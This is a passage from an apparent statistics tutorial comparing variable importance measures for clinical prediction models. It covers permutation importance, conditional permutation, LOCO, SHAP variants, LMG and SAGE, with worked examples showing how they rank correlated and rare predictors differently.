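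Most clinical cohorts mix yes/no diagnoses with blood tests that take dozens of values, so an uncorrected impurity ranking tends to place the blood tests too high.

Correlation can also mislead impurity importance, even if every predictor is continuous. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (Fröhlich, Durst and Behr, 2025) reports a simulation in which the outcome was the sum of two predictors plus noise. These two predictors had a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Three other predictors had no effect on the outcome, but each had a correlation of 0.8 with both of the real ones. The three irrelevant predictors got the highest average scores. Each carries information about both real predictors, so its correlation with the outcome is 0.80, compared with 0.75 for either real one. A tree that picks the best single split will therefore often split on an irrelevant predictor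 first.

Random forests can select uncorrelated predictors more often than correlated ones. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* describes earlier work by Nicodemus and Malley, who counted all the splits in a forest and found this pattern unless the effect was large, such as an odds ratio of 5.

### How shuffling creates impossible patients

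Permutation importance has a different problem with correlated predictors. Shuffling one and leaving the others in place creates patients who could not exist. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes sex and pregnancy, where shuffling produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. In a clinical cohort, shuffling might combine a normal creatinine level with the kidney filtration rate of someone in kidney failure, even though laboratories usually calculate that rate from creatinine. The training data contain no such patients, so the model has to extrapolate, and any resulting errors count towards the predictor's importance.

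Hooker and Mentch showed the effect with 2,000 simulated observations and ten predictors whose true coefficients they knew. Two of the predictors had coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked this pair above three uncorrelated predictors with the same coefficient, and often above one with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regression kept the correct order because the true relationship was linear and the model extrapolated correctly.

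A simpler simulation shows how this happens in a forest. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was correlated with x₁ at 0.9. In almost all of the 200 training points, x₁ and x₂ were both low or both high. Shuffling x₂ created many points with a low x₁ and a high x₂, where the trees had almost no data. For these points, the trees averaged outcomes from neighbouring regions, including the one where both values were high. The forest's predictions therefore changed with x₂, which gave this irrelevant predictor a positive score.

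Small samples make this worse. When Hooker and Mentch varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000, even a weak correlation inflated the pair's rank in the smallest samples, but this effect disappeared in larger ones.

The size of the error also depends on the model. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to house-price data. Shuffling one predictor, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices was 84, so predicting the average price for every house would have been far more accurate. When the team restricted the shuffle to more realistic combinations, the error rose by only 0.72. The scores from a random forest changed much less, probably because a forest averages observed outcomes and so cannot predict outside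 their range.

Irrelevant predictors can receive high importance scores even when the model predicts almost perfectly. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations in which x₂ was a near-copy of x₁ and neither was related to the outcome. Their linear model with interactions explained more than 99% of the variation in the test data. It included the terms 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which nearly cancel out when x₁ and x₂ are almost equal.

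Shuffling x₁ stops the terms from cancelling. If both values are 1 and the shuffle replaces x₁ with −1, the sum of the two terms changes from 0 to −0.72. Across all observations, these two terms alone add about 2 × 0.36² = 0.26 to the squared error, roughly 25 times the model's original error of 0.0103. Permutation importance correctly shows that this model uses x₁ and x₂, but a reader could easily mistake this for evidence that they are related to the outcome.

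Ewald and colleagues show that a non-zero permutation score guarantees an association with the outcome only if the predictor is independent of the other predictors among patients with the same outcome. They consider such independence unrealistic in most data.

A useful predictor can also look unimportant when it shares information with other predictors. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*, a study of donor organ quality and survival after transplantation, notes that a predictor may score low if other combinations of predictors lead to the same prediction.

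### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation shuffles a predictor's values while keeping them consistent with each patient's other predictors. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) introduced it in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*. They explain that ordinary permutation gives a predictor a positive score if it is associated with either the outcome or the other predictors, although only the association with the outcome is of interest.

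In one example, hospitals with more complications after surgery also have more deaths, but the association disappears among equally ill patients. The complication rate predicts mortality on its own but adds little if we already know how ill the patients are. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature*, a letter about random forests, says a high importance score for such a predictor is "not outright wrong", because there is more than one reasonable concept of importance. The score may still surprise readers who are used to regression coefficients, which adjust for the other predictors.

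The 2008 method works on one tree at a time:

1. Select the other predictors that are correlated with the one of interest. Strobl and colleagues used a threshold of 0.2.
2. Use the tree's own cut-points on those predictors to sort the out-of-bag patients into cells.
3. Shuffle the predictor of interest within each cell and measure the loss of accuracy.
4. Repeat for every tree and average the results.

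In data on 310 amino acid sequences, this moved one predictor from eleventh place to seventh, ahead of two others whose original scores came partly from correlations with influential predictors. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, treat the threshold in step 1 as a setting that can bring the scores closer to conditional or to ordinary permutation importance. In a small cohort, some cells may contain only one or two patients, which leaves little to shuffle. Strobl and colleagues acknowledge that small cells can make the scores more variable, although this caused no serious trouble in their simulations.

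A second version works with any model. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, describe these steps:

1. Fit an extra model that predicts the predictor of interest from all the others.
2. Subtract each patient's predicted value from the actual value. The difference, called the residual, is the part that the other predictors do not explain.
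3. Shuffle the residuals among the patients and add them to the predicted values.
4. Put the new values into the original model and measure the rise in error.

Suppose the extra model predicts weight from height and waist size. One man weighs 95 kg and his predicted weight is 92 kg, so his residual is +3 kg. A smaller man weighs 58 kg and his predicted weight is 60 kg, so his residual is −2 kg. Exchanging the residuals gives them weights of 90 kg and 63 kg, both plausible. An ordinary shuffle could have given the smaller man a weight of 95 kg.

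This procedure assumes that the residuals follow the same pattern for every kind of patient. It also works poorly for yes/no predictors such as diabetes, because adding a residual to a predicted probability rarely gives exactly 0 or 1. Chamma and colleagues offer an alternative that draws the new value from similar patients, meaning those in the same final group of a random forest.

When blood test results are skewed, adding a large residual to a low predicted value can give an impossible result, such as a negative concentration. Borgonovo and colleagues solve this by converting each predictor to a bell-shaped scale before the shuffle and back afterwards, which keeps every value within the observed range. But the combinations of values are only guaranteed to be realistic if the dependence between predictors has a particular form, called a Gaussian copula.

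Conditional permutation can push correlated predictors far down the ranking. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the true conditional scores for Hooker and Mentch's ten-predictor simulation. Each of the two correlated predictors would score 0.167 if they were independent, but only 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9, below the 0.044 of a predictor with half their coefficient. Ordinary permutation in a forest had often ranked the same pair above a predictor with a larger coefficient.

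### Leaving a predictor out

Leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, removes the predictor and refits the model:

1. Fit the model with all the predictors and measure its error on held-out patients.
2. Fit it again without the predictor of interest and measure the error on the same patients.
3. Subtract the first error from the second.

LOCO estimates how much worse predictions would be if a hospital stopped collecting the predictor. It doesn't change any patient's values, so it creates no impossible combinations of them. The refitted model can partly make up for the missing predictor by giving more weight to correlated ones. For linear regression with squared error, Hooker and Mentch show that the conditional permutation score is about twice the LOCO score, so both give the same ranking.

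Refitting can greatly change how important a predictor appears, as Lu and Ishwaran's heart-failure data show. When they set the coefficient for exercise time to zero in the model with 39 predictors, exercise time ranked third, with a score of 1.37. They also fitted a series of smaller models, in which adding exercise time to peak oxygen uptake and blood urea nitrogen (a marker of kidney function) lowered the error only from 30.81% to 30.80%. Exercise time and peak oxygen uptake come from the same stress test, so they probably carry much of the same information. Adding the patient's sex then lowered the error to 30.01%, although sex had scored only 0.52 in the full model.

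### Why two near-duplicates can both score close to zero

Of the invented markers A, B and C from the discussion of ridge and lasso, only A and B carry almost the same information. A linear model with all three explains 33% of the variation in the outcome. Leaving out A lowers this by 3.1 percentage points, B by 0.2 and C by 7.8, so LOCO ranks C first. However, leaving out both A and B lowers it by 25 points, because together they carry most of the predictive information, but either one can largely replace the other.

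If A and B were identical, both would have a LOCO score of zero. Their conditional permutation scores would also be zero, because each would predict the other perfectly, leaving no residuals to shuffle. Chamma and colleagues stress that this follows from the definition of conditional importance and is not a fault in the calculation.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion argue in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) that a predictor should score zero exactly when it adds no information to the others. SAGE, a measure related to SHAP, breaks this rule by giving credit to irrelevant predictors that are correlated with relevant ones. The rule only makes sense if no predictor is an exact function of the others, so analysts have to remove or group duplicates first. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling pairs of predictors together and then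 refitting the model. In the coronary artery study, for example, analysts could leave out all three inflammation indices at once to see what they contribute together.

### How reliable are conditional scores?

Conditional permutation and LOCO each depend on two fitted models. LOCO compares a model that includes the predictor with one that does not. Conditional permutation uses the full model and a model of how the predictor depends on the other predictors.

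In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026) prove that when a predictor adds nothing to the others, its conditional permutation score approaches the correct value of zero if either of the method's two models is accurate. LOCO needs both of its models to be accurate, because errors in one do not generally cancel errors in the other. In linear models, doubling the number of training patients would cut the bias of conditional permutation to about a quarter and that of LOCO to about a half, because the first shrinks quadratically and the second linearly.

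This could help in cohorts with few events, because the extra model does not use the outcome and so can learn from every patient. In the Belgrade cohort, it could learn from all 506 patients, even though the 53 admissions may be too few for a reliable model of heart failure. But the proof describes what happens as samples grow, and this protection applies only to predictors that add nothing. It does not ensure that useful predictors are ranked in the right order.

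Conditional permutation also improves significance tests. Chamma and colleagues simulated 300 observations with 100 predictors in correlated groups and tested whether each predictor's score was above zero. As the correlations increased, ordinary permutation produced too many false positives, while conditional permutation kept them at the intended rate. The two methods were almost equally good at ranking relevant predictors above irrelevant ones, so conditioning mainly affected which predictors passed the test. In data on 8,357 volunteers from UK Biobank, a large British health study, ordinary permutation found 66 brain measurements important for predicting age, and conditional permutation rejected 16 of them.

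This test assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution. Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that this approximation fails when a predictor adds nothing, because the usual estimate of the score's variance becomes too small. They corrected the estimate and proved that the new test keeps false positives at the intended rate in large samples. The test examines each predictor separately, so two predictors can both be significant without any evidence about which should rank higher.

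## How do SHAP values rank predictors?

A predictor's SHAP value is its share of the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction. Researchers rank predictors by the average size of these shares across the cohort. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It divides the difference among the predictors using a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players.

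### Sharing out one patient's prediction

In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) illustrate the rule with a model that has two yes/no predictors, fever and cough. The model gives a risk score of 80 to patients with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average score is 20.

Take a patient who has both symptoms. If we know nothing about her, our best guess is the average, 20. If we learn that she has a fever, the guess rises to 40, because half of the patients with a fever also have a cough. Learning about the cough then raises it to 80. If we learn about the cough first, the two changes are the other way round. The SHAP value is the average over both orders:

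| Order | Credit to fever | Credit to cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | +20 | +40 |
| Cough, then fever | +40 | +20 |
| Average (SHAP value) | +30 | +30 |

Lundberg and colleagues showed this model to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer.

They then changed the model so that a cough added 10 points on its own. The average score becomes 25 and the patient's score becomes 90, which gives SHAP values of 30 for fever and 35 for cough. The mean absolute SHAP values over all four kinds of patient are 20 for fever and 25 for cough. Impurity importance ranks fever above cough, because the tree now splits on cough first and the later split on fever reduces the variance more (800 against 625). SHAP values cannot fail in this way, because a predictor's SHAP value never falls when the model changes to give that predictor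 a larger effect at all values of the other predictors.

### The general formula

With more predictors, the calculation is the same but there are more orders to average. For predictor j,

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)].

Here M is the number of predictors, S is a set of predictors that does not include j, |S| is the number of predictors in S, and v(S) is the expected prediction when we know only the values of the predictors in S. The sum runs over every possible S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the predictors in which exactly those in S come before j. With three predictors, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each of the two sets with one predictor, and 1/3 when S contains both of the others.

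In every order, the changes start at the average prediction and end at the patient's own, so the shares always add up to the difference:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M = patient's prediction − average prediction.

Lundberg and Lee prove that SHAP values are the only way to divide a prediction among the predictors so that the shares add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction, missing predictors get no share, and a predictor's share never falls when its effect grows.

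The 16 predictors in the Belgrade study form 65,536 sets and about 21 trillion orders, so software needs shortcuts. One shortcut, Kernel SHAP, works with any model. It evaluates a sample of the sets and estimates each predictor's share with a weighted regression.

### Filling in the predictors that are not yet known

A model fitted to 16 predictors cannot make a prediction from three, so the software has to fill in the other 13. Marginal SHAP takes the missing values from patients across the whole cohort and averages the resulting predictions. Conditional SHAP takes them only from patients who resemble the patient being explained on the known predictors. If a patient's known values include a high creatinine level, marginal SHAP will often fill in a normal kidney filtration rate, while conditional SHAP will fill in a low one.

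The choice makes no difference to the fever example, because its two symptoms are independent. It matters a great deal when a predictor the model doesn't use is correlated with one it does. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give an extreme case in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. The model's output is x₁, which is 1 for half the cases and 0 for the rest. A second predictor, x₂, always equals x₁, but the model never uses it.

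When x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. Marginal SHAP assigns all 0.5 to x₁, because changing x₂ never changes the output. Conditional SHAP assigns 0.25 to each predictor. If we learn x₂ first, we know that x₁ must also be 1, so the expected prediction rises to 1 and learning x₁ afterwards adds nothing.

The unused predictor gets less credit when the correlation is weaker. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) derive the average squared conditional SHAP values for a linear model with normally distributed predictors. For x₁ with coefficient β and x₂ with coefficient zero, the averages are (1 − 3ρ²/4)β² and ρ²β²/4, where ρ is the correlation between x₁ and x₂. The table converts these formulas to mean absolute SHAP for β = 1 and adds an uncorrelated predictor, x₃, with a coefficient of 0.4. All three predictors are standardised.

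| Method | Correlation of x₁ and x₂ | x₁ (used) | x₂ (unused) | x₃ (used) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | any | 0.80 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Conditional | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Conditional | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

At a correlation of 0.9, conditional SHAP ranks a predictor that the model ignores above one that it uses.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages but suggested marginal averages as an approximation, assuming that the predictors are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP values should be defined with marginal averages instead, because SHAP explains the output of an algorithm, and anyone can change one input to an algorithm without changing the others, even if the inputs are closely related in real patients.

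Like ordinary permutation, marginal SHAP creates combinations of predictor values that no real patient could have, and the model's predictions for these may be badly wrong. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) cites earlier work in which this led to incorrect explanations when predictors were highly correlated. Zhu and Apley consider both versions of SHAP unsatisfactory and propose a measure that adds up the effects of small changes in a predictor, staying close to combinations that occur in the data.

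The better version for a ranking depends on the question. Marginal SHAP suits ranking predictors by how much a fitted model relies on them, as long as the model behaves sensibly for unusual combinations of predictor values. Conditional SHAP gives credit to any predictor that helps us guess the model's prediction. A predictor can therefore have a high conditional value even if the model doesn't use it or it adds nothing to the other predictors.

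### SHAP values in a linear model

In a linear model, the marginal SHAP value has a simple form:

φⱼ = bⱼ × (xⱼ − mean of xⱼ).

In a linear model, learning a patient's age replaces the average age with the patient's own. This changes the prediction by the same amount whether we learn age first or last, so averaging over the possible orders makes no difference. If age has a coefficient of 0.05 per year and the mean age is 60, a 72-year-old has a SHAP value of 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 for age.

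Mean absolute SHAP is therefore the size of the coefficient multiplied by the predictor's average distance from its mean. For a bell-shaped predictor, that distance is about 0.8 standard deviations. If every predictor is bell-shaped, the SHAP ranking matches the ranking by standardised coefficients. The same holds for a logistic regression if the SHAP values explain the log odds.

Rankings by mean absolute SHAP and by standardised coefficient can differ for yes/no predictors. If a share q of patients have a factor, its average distance from the mean is 2q(1 − q). When q is 10%, this distance is 0.18, or 0.6 of the standard deviation, so SHAP ranks rare factors even lower than standardised coefficients do. For example, a factor present in 10% of patients with a coefficient of 1.2 has a standardised coefficient of 0.36, so it ranks above a bell-shaped blood test at 0.30. The blood test ranks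 higher by mean absolute SHAP, at 0.24 against 0.22.

The meaning of a SHAP value also depends on the meaning of the coefficient. Heinze and colleagues' model predicts body fat from weight, height and abdomen circumference, and its coefficient for weight is −0.215 per kilogram. A man 10 kg heavier than average therefore has a SHAP value of −2.15 percentage points for weight, even though heavier men in that study generally had more body fat.

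### From patients to a ranking

To rank the predictors, researchers drop the signs and average:

mean absolute SHAP of predictor j = (1/n) Σ |φⱼ for patient i|.

If SHAP values were averaged without first taking their absolute values, every predictor in a linear model would score zero, because its positive and negative values cancel exactly. However, the absolute values no longer add up to a meaningful total. Zhu and Apley point out that the property that justifies SHAP values for a single patient does not carry over to their mean absolute values.

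SHAP values also combine a predictor's own effect with its interactions. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the average prediction is 5. Knowing only x₁ raises it to 10, knowing only x₂ lowers it to 3, and knowing both gives 12. The separate effects of +5 and −2 would give 8, so the interaction adds 4. SHAP splits the interaction equally, so x₁ gets 5 + 2 = 7 and x₂ gets −2 + 2 = 0. A predictor whose effect depends on another one can therefore have a SHAP value of zero even though it changes the prediction.

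The order can also depend on whether the values explain log odds or probabilities. According to the documentation for the SHAP software, its tree explainer uses log odds by default for XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting program, but probabilities for random forests from the Python library scikit-learn. Here is an invented cohort, half of it under 60, in which each marker is positive in half of each age group:

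| | Marker A | Marker B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under 60, negative or positive | 0.1% or 2% | no effect |
| Risk at 60 or over, negative or positive | no effect | 20% or 50% |
| Mean absolute SHAP, log odds | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, probability | 0.5 points | 7.5 points |

Marker A ranks first on the log-odds scale because it multiplies a tiny risk by 20, while Marker B ranks first on the probability scale because it changes absolute risk far more. A study that compares SHAP rankings from a boosted model and a random forest may therefore be comparing two scales as well as two models.

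### What TreeSHAP computes

Most clinical SHAP rankings for forests and boosted trees come from TreeSHAP, an algorithm that Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018. At each split in a tree, the algorithm follows the patient's branch if the predictor's value is known. Otherwise, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training patients who took it. It does this for all sets of predictors at once, which makes it fast enough for models with thousands of trees.

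This version, called path-dependent TreeSHAP, needs no data beyond the counts stored in the trees. But its values are generally neither marginal nor conditional when predictors are correlated, because they depend on the order of the splits. Suppose that fever and cough tend to occur together. Of 100 patients, 40 have both, 40 have neither, 10 have only a fever and 10 have only a cough. The score is again 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for the rest, so the average is 32. Two trees can produce exactly these predictions, one by splitting on fever first and the other by splitting on cough first. For a patient with both symptoms, the SHAP values are:

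| Method | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on fever first | 36 | 12 |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on cough first | 12 | 36 |
| Marginal, either tree | 24 | 24 |
| Conditional, either tree | 24 | 24 |

In the first tree, knowing that a patient has a fever leads to the branch where 80% of patients have a cough, so the expected score rises from 32 to 64. Knowing only that a patient has a cough raises it to 40, because the tree splits on fever first and the calculation weights the two branches by the share of the whole cohort with a fever, 50%. Over all 100 patients, fever has a mean absolute SHAP value of 26.0 and cough has 16.4. The second tree gives the reverse ranking.

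Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, found the same problem in two trees that compute the same function but have different top predictors for a substantial part of the data. Liu and colleagues prove that more data does not necessarily remove the error. A forest may average out some of the error because its trees split in different orders, but the result is not guaranteed to equal the marginal value.

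The second version, interventional TreeSHAP, calculates marginal SHAP values. It needs a background sample, the group of patients from whom it takes the missing values. Filom and colleagues show that the variance of its error is inversely proportional to the size of that sample. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 patients, but Liu and colleagues report that the software uses at most 100. An analyst who supplies a cohort of 300 may therefore get values based on a background sample of only 100.

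The background sample also sets the average against which each patient is compared. The 72-year-old with a SHAP value of 0.6 for age would instead have a value of −0.2 if the background patients had a mean age of 76. Since version 0.47, the software has used the marginal method by default if the analyst supplies a background sample and the path-dependent method otherwise. Two teams with the same model can therefore publish different SHAP rankings without deliberately choosing different methods.

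### Sharing out explained variance or accuracy

The LMG method, which Lindeman, Merenda and Gold described in 1980, averaged over orders long before SHAP. It uses the same formula, but v(S) is the share of the outcome's variance (R²) that a linear regression on the predictors in S explains. A predictor's score is the average increase in R² from adding it, taken over all the orders in which the predictors could enter the model. The scores add up to the R² of the full model.

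Dominance analysis compares how much each predictor adds to R² when it joins models containing different sets of the other predictors. One predictor completely dominates another if it adds more to R² whichever of the remaining predictors are already in the model. Often neither predictor completely dominates the other, so analysts average each predictor's gains within each model size and then across sizes. This average is called general dominance and equals the LMG score. For logistic regression, analysts replace R² with a similar measure of fit.

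These methods refit the model for every set of predictors. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, describes Shapley regression values, a related method for correlated predictors, as a "brute force" way to get such shares. SHAP instead keeps one fitted model and fills in values for the predictors left out of each set.

The invented markers A, B and C from the discussion of ridge and lasso show how much it matters what the formula shares out. A and B are the near-duplicates. All the scores below describe the same unpenalised linear model:

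| Marker | Marginal mean absolute SHAP | Conditional mean absolute SHAP | LMG (points of R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.24 | 14.1 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.20 | 11.2 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.22 | 7.8 |

LMG ranks B second because B predicts the outcome well on its own, and almost all of B's score comes from the orders in which it enters the model before A. Both SHAP rankings put C second, and LOCO puts C first. LMG suits a reader who wants near-duplicate predictors to share credit for what they jointly explain. It is misleading for someone deciding which test to drop, since removing B would lose only 0.2 points.

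SAGE extends this idea to any model and any loss. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) defines v(S) as how much the model's error falls when it uses the predictors in S instead of predicting the average for everyone. If the loss is squared error and the model is the best possible, v(S) is the variance that S explains. For a correct linear model with normally distributed predictors, SAGE with conditional averages therefore gives the LMG scores.

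Like LMG, it also assigns importance to irrelevant predictors. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated two predictors with a correlation of 0.6 and an outcome that depended on only one of them. SAGE gave the irrelevant predictor a clearly positive score even with 10,000 observations. In theory, that predictor's share of the explained variance is half of 0.6², or 18%.

Covert and colleagues tested SAGE on five datasets by retraining models on thousands of subsets of predictors and measuring how closely each subset's total importance correlated with the model's performance. SAGE had the highest correlation on three datasets and came close on the other two. But its correlation was never more than 0.003 higher than that of ordinary permutation importance, so SAGE's theoretical advantages made little practical difference in this test.

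### Why noise can get large SHAP values

Mean absolute SHAP measures how far a predictor moves the model's predictions, whether towards the patients' actual outcomes or away from them. The formula does not include those outcomes. If they were shuffled among the held-out patients, every SHAP value would stay the same, but the model's AUC would fall to about 0.5.

Suppose a standardised marker is pure noise and unrelated to the other predictors, but a linear model fitted to a small cohort gives it a coefficient of 0.2. Its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.16, which makes it look useful. However, the marker increases the model's squared error on new patients by 0.2² = 0.04, so its SAGE value is −0.04, and its permutation importance is zero on average.

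SHAP values can rank predictors even when none of them is related to the outcome. The textbook chapter *Feature Importance* describes a support vector machine trained on 200 cases with 50 random predictors, all unrelated to the outcome. Its average error was 0.29 on the training data and 0.82 on test data, slightly worse than the 0.78 from always predicting the mean. The model's predictions still vary from case to case, and SHAP values must add up to that variation, so some of the 50 predictors must have SHAP values above zero and one will rank first.

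SHAP can also assign importance to irrelevant predictors when the model finds the real signal. *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection* (2021) reports simulations with six predictors, three of them irrelevant. XGBoost's own importance measure and SHAP both identified the strongest predictor. When the outcome was noisy, though, both gave similar scores to the other five, and SHAP gave the irrelevant ones more importance than XGBoost's measure did.

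Calculating mean absolute SHAP on held-out patients does little to correct this, because the model responds to the noise predictor in new patients much as it did in the old ones. The online manual mlr3book notes that training and test data generally give more similar results for measures based on predictions, such as SHAP, than for measures based on performance. In the pneumonia study, where the forest overfitted badly, the SHAP values may partly reflect memorised noise, and the SHAP chart does not show how much.

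Analysts can account for the observed outcomes by applying SHAP to each patient's loss instead of the prediction. The SHAP software can do this for log-loss with marginal values. Averaging the results with their signs gives a version of SAGE. Analysts need to keep the signs because a negative average means that the predictor made the predictions worse. *LLpowershap* (2024), which uses loss-based values to select predictors, reports that noise predictors scored lower on test data than on training data.

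## Why do the methods disagree even without sampling error?

Two importance measures can rank the same predictors differently by chance, because a small cohort gives only a rough estimate of each score. They can also disagree when the scores are known exactly. In the two invented examples below, the researcher knows the true model and the exact distribution of every predictor, so the scores are those that an unlimited number of patients would give.

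### A rare factor and a common one

A logistic model has two predictors that are independent of each other. One is a yes/no factor present in 5% of patients, with an odds ratio of 4 (a coefficient of 1.386). The other is a blood marker with a bell-shaped distribution, which adds 0.30 to the log odds per standard deviation.

| Measure | Rare factor | Blood marker | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
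| Coefficient (marker per standard deviation) | 1.386 | 0.300 | Rare factor |
| Standardised coefficient | 0.302 | 0.300 | Nearly tied |
| Mean absolute SHAP (log odds) | 0.132 | 0.239 | Blood marker |

The rare factor has a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.218, so its standardised coefficient is 1.386 × 0.218 = 0.302. Its SHAP value is 1.386 × 0.95 = 1.317 for the 5% of patients who have it and −1.386 × 0.05 = −0.069 for the other 95%. Its mean absolute SHAP value is therefore 0.05 × 1.317 + 0.95 × 0.069 = 0.132, compared with 0.30 × 0.798 = 0.239 for the marker.

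The raw coefficient compares a patient who has the factor with one who does not, regardless of how many patients have it. The standardised coefficient measures how much a predictor spreads out the log odds across the cohort. Mean absolute SHAP measures how far the predictor moves a patient's prediction on average. The marker has the larger SHAP value in about 78% of patients, but the rare factor has a far larger one in almost everyone who has it.

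The last two measures differ only in how they average patients' distances from the mean. A standard deviation squares the distances, so a few very large ones count heavily, while mean absolute SHAP counts each in proportion to its size. Zhu and Apley note that some researchers average squared SHAP values instead. Doing so here would restore the near-tie, at 0.091 for the rare yes/no factor and 0.090 for the marker. If the yes/no factor were present in 5% to 9.5% of patients, it would rank first by standardised coefficient but second by mean absolute SHAP.

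Permutation importance can rank either of the two nearly tied predictors first, depending on how common the complication is, even when their coefficients stay the same. When the model is correct and the predictors are independent, shuffling a predictor raises the log-loss by the predictor's coefficient times its covariance with the outcome. If a patient with an average marker value and without the rare factor has a 10% risk, the log-loss rises by 0.0137 for the rare factor and 0.0088 for the marker, so the rare factor ranks first. If that risk is 50%, the rises are 0.0195 and 0.0216, and the marker ranks first.

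### Two correlated predictors and an independent one

The second example has a numeric outcome:

Y = 0.5X₁ + 0.4X₂ + 0.45X₃ + noise.

All three predictors have a bell-shaped distribution, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.9, like two blood tests that track the same process, and X₃ is independent of both.

**Permutation importance.** Shuffling X₁ gives each patient another patient's value, which changes the prediction by 0.5 times the difference between the two values. The difference between two independent values has a variance of 2, so the squared error rises by 2 × 0.5² = 0.50. The same calculation gives 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 for X₂ and 2 × 0.45² = 0.405 for X₃.

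When LOCO leaves out X₁, the refitted model can recover most of it from X₂, which explains 0.9² = 81% of the variance in X₁. The model loses only the remaining 19%, so the error rises by 0.5² × 0.19 = 0.0475. Leaving out X₂ raises the error by 0.4² × 0.19 = 0.0304. The model can't recover X₃ from the other variables, so leaving it out raises the error by the full 0.45² = 0.2025.

**Explained variance averaged over orders (LMG).** Alone, X₁ explains (0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4)² = 0.7396 of the outcome's variance, because it also carries most of the information in X₂. If X₂ is already in the model, X₁ adds only 0.0475. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the average is 0.394. X₂ explains 0.7225 alone and adds 0.0304 after X₁, which averages 0.376. X₃ adds 0.2025 in every order. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, derive a general formula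 for two predictors that gives the same split between X₁ and X₂.

**SHAP.** The marginal version multiplies each coefficient by 0.798, so it must follow the order of the coefficients. The conditional version gives each patient a value of 0.68X₁ − 0.225X₂ for X₁ and 0.625X₂ − 0.18X₁ for X₂. Zhu and Apley's formula for the average square of the conditional values of X₁, with coefficients β₁ and β₂ and correlation ρ, is

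(β₁ + ρβ₂/2)² + (ρβ₁/2)² − ρ²β₁(β₁ + ρβ₂/2).

This equals 0.238 here. The corresponding figures are 0.221 for X₂ and 0.203 for X₃. The table converts them to mean absolute values.

| Measure | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.500 | 0.320 | 0.405 | X₁, X₃, X₂ |
| Mean absolute SHAP, marginal | 0.399 | 0.319 | 0.359 | X₁, X₃, X₂ |
| LOCO | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.203 | X₃, X₁, X₂ |
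| Conditional permutation importance | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.405 | X₃, X₁, X₂ |
| Variance explained alone | 0.740 | 0.723 | 0.203 | X₁, X₂, X₃ |
| LMG | 0.394 | 0.376 | 0.203 | X₁, X₂, X₃ |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 0.389 | 0.375 | 0.359 | X₁, X₂, X₃ |

X₃ comes first, second or last depending on the measure. The rank correlation between the LOCO and LMG orders is −0.5, even though both describe the same perfectly known model. If X₁ and X₂ were uncorrelated, every measure in the table would give the order X₁, X₃, X₂. But LMG ranks X₂ above X₃ once the correlation between X₁ and X₂ passes 0.20, and LOCO ranks X₃ above X₁ once it passes 0.44.

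Conditional permutation importance is twice LOCO in every column, as Hooker and Mentch found for linear regression. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the same ratio holds under squared error for a true model of any shape, as long as the predictions are the best possible.

### Which question each order answers

The order X₁, X₃, X₂ ranks the predictors by how much the prediction changes when one predictor changes and the others are held fixed. This ranking is useful for checking how a risk calculator behaves.

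LOCO's ranking, with X₃ at the top, suits a hospital deciding which single test to drop. Dropping X₂ would barely reduce the variance explained. The ranking would not suit a hospital that could afford only one test, because X₃ alone explains 0.2025 of the variance, while X₁ alone explains 0.7396.

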